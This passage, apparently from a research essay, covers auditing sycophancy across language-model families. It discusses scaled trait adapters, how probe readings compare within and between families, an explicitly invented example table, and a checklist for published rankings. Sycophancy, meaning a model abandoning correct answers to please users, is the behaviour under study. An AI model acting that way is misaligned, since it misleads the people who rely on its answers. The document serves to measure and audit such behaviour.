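At a scale s of 0 the model is unchanged, and at 0.5 it gets half of the trained change. As s increased, the target trait moved mostly in one direction, and the models kept their performance on capability benchmarks at moderate scales. *Personality Vector*, by Sun, Baek and Kim, describes a related method, which subtracts a model's original weights from its weights after training on a personality trait and merges the difference into a model.

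For the league table, a researcher would train a sycophancy adapter for each family and apply it at different scales to make five versions of each model. People would rate every version's responses to the same prompts, and a program would count how often each version abandons a correct answer. These measurements would serve as the true trait level instead of the scale, because a scale of 0.5 may change Llama much more than Gemma. The researcher would fix the layer, the extraction prompts and the calibration before seeing any of these results.

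The analysis must keep comparisons within a family separate from comparisons between families. In this invented example, the readings are perfect within each family:

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A, behavior | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Family A, reading | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Family B, behavior | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 |
| Family B, reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

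The readings correctly order all 20 pairs of models from the same family, but only 3 of the 25 pairs from different families. A researcher who tested only within families would conclude that the readout works. In the real experiment, this pattern would mean that readings follow behavior in each model but lack a common scale. If calibration then raised the number of correctly ordered mixed pairs from 3 to, say, 23, that would be strong evidence that calibrated rankings work.

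Researchers can also use adapters to test whether the readout tracks the right trait. *Persona Cartography* found that the effects of different adapters add up approximately, so they could combine one that raises warmth with one that lowers sycophancy. If the readout ranks the resulting model as highly sycophantic, it is measuring warmth. They could also train an adapter by the same procedure but without a target trait, which would show how much the training itself moves the readings.

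Five versions of Llama share an architecture, a history and probably a zero point, so they are not five independent models. With three families, the order of the zero points would be right by chance one time in six, no matter how many versions of each model the researcher makes. The existing adapters would be enough for a pilot study, but a decisive test would need perhaps eight or ten families. It would also need to include unmodified models, because an adapter might change activations differently from the training that makes one company's chatbot more flattering than another's.

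### What a published ranking should state

Someone reading a ranking can judge it only if the auditor reports how it came about. At a minimum, this should include:

- The exact checkpoints, numerical precision, system prompt and chat template. When Chaudhary and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with three different templates, the default one gave a substantially higher AUROC than the others.
- How the auditor extracted each direction and chose each layer, and whether that choice used the same data as the ranking. The best layer in Manek's models ranged from almost the first to almost the last.
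- Every model left out and the reason, including models with no usable direction.
- The unit and zero point of the scores, the anchors behind them, and the results under other reasonable scalings. Tsatsos reports cosine similarities under three.
- The relation between readings and behavior inside each model, with a floor and a ceiling for any probe score.
- The results of specificity controls, including a direction for a related trait such as warmth.
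- Who or what scored the behavior. Contreras did not let any judge model rate models from its own developer, and compared the judges with 151 human raters.
- The uncertainty of each position, how many combinations of layer and method the auditor tried, and which positions change under another method.

An auditor who has all this may end up with only a partial ranking. The auditor might report that model B's sycophancy readout is higher than model A's on both workplace and medical anchors, by a margin that no change of method could reverse, that C and D are too close to separate, and that E has no usable direction.
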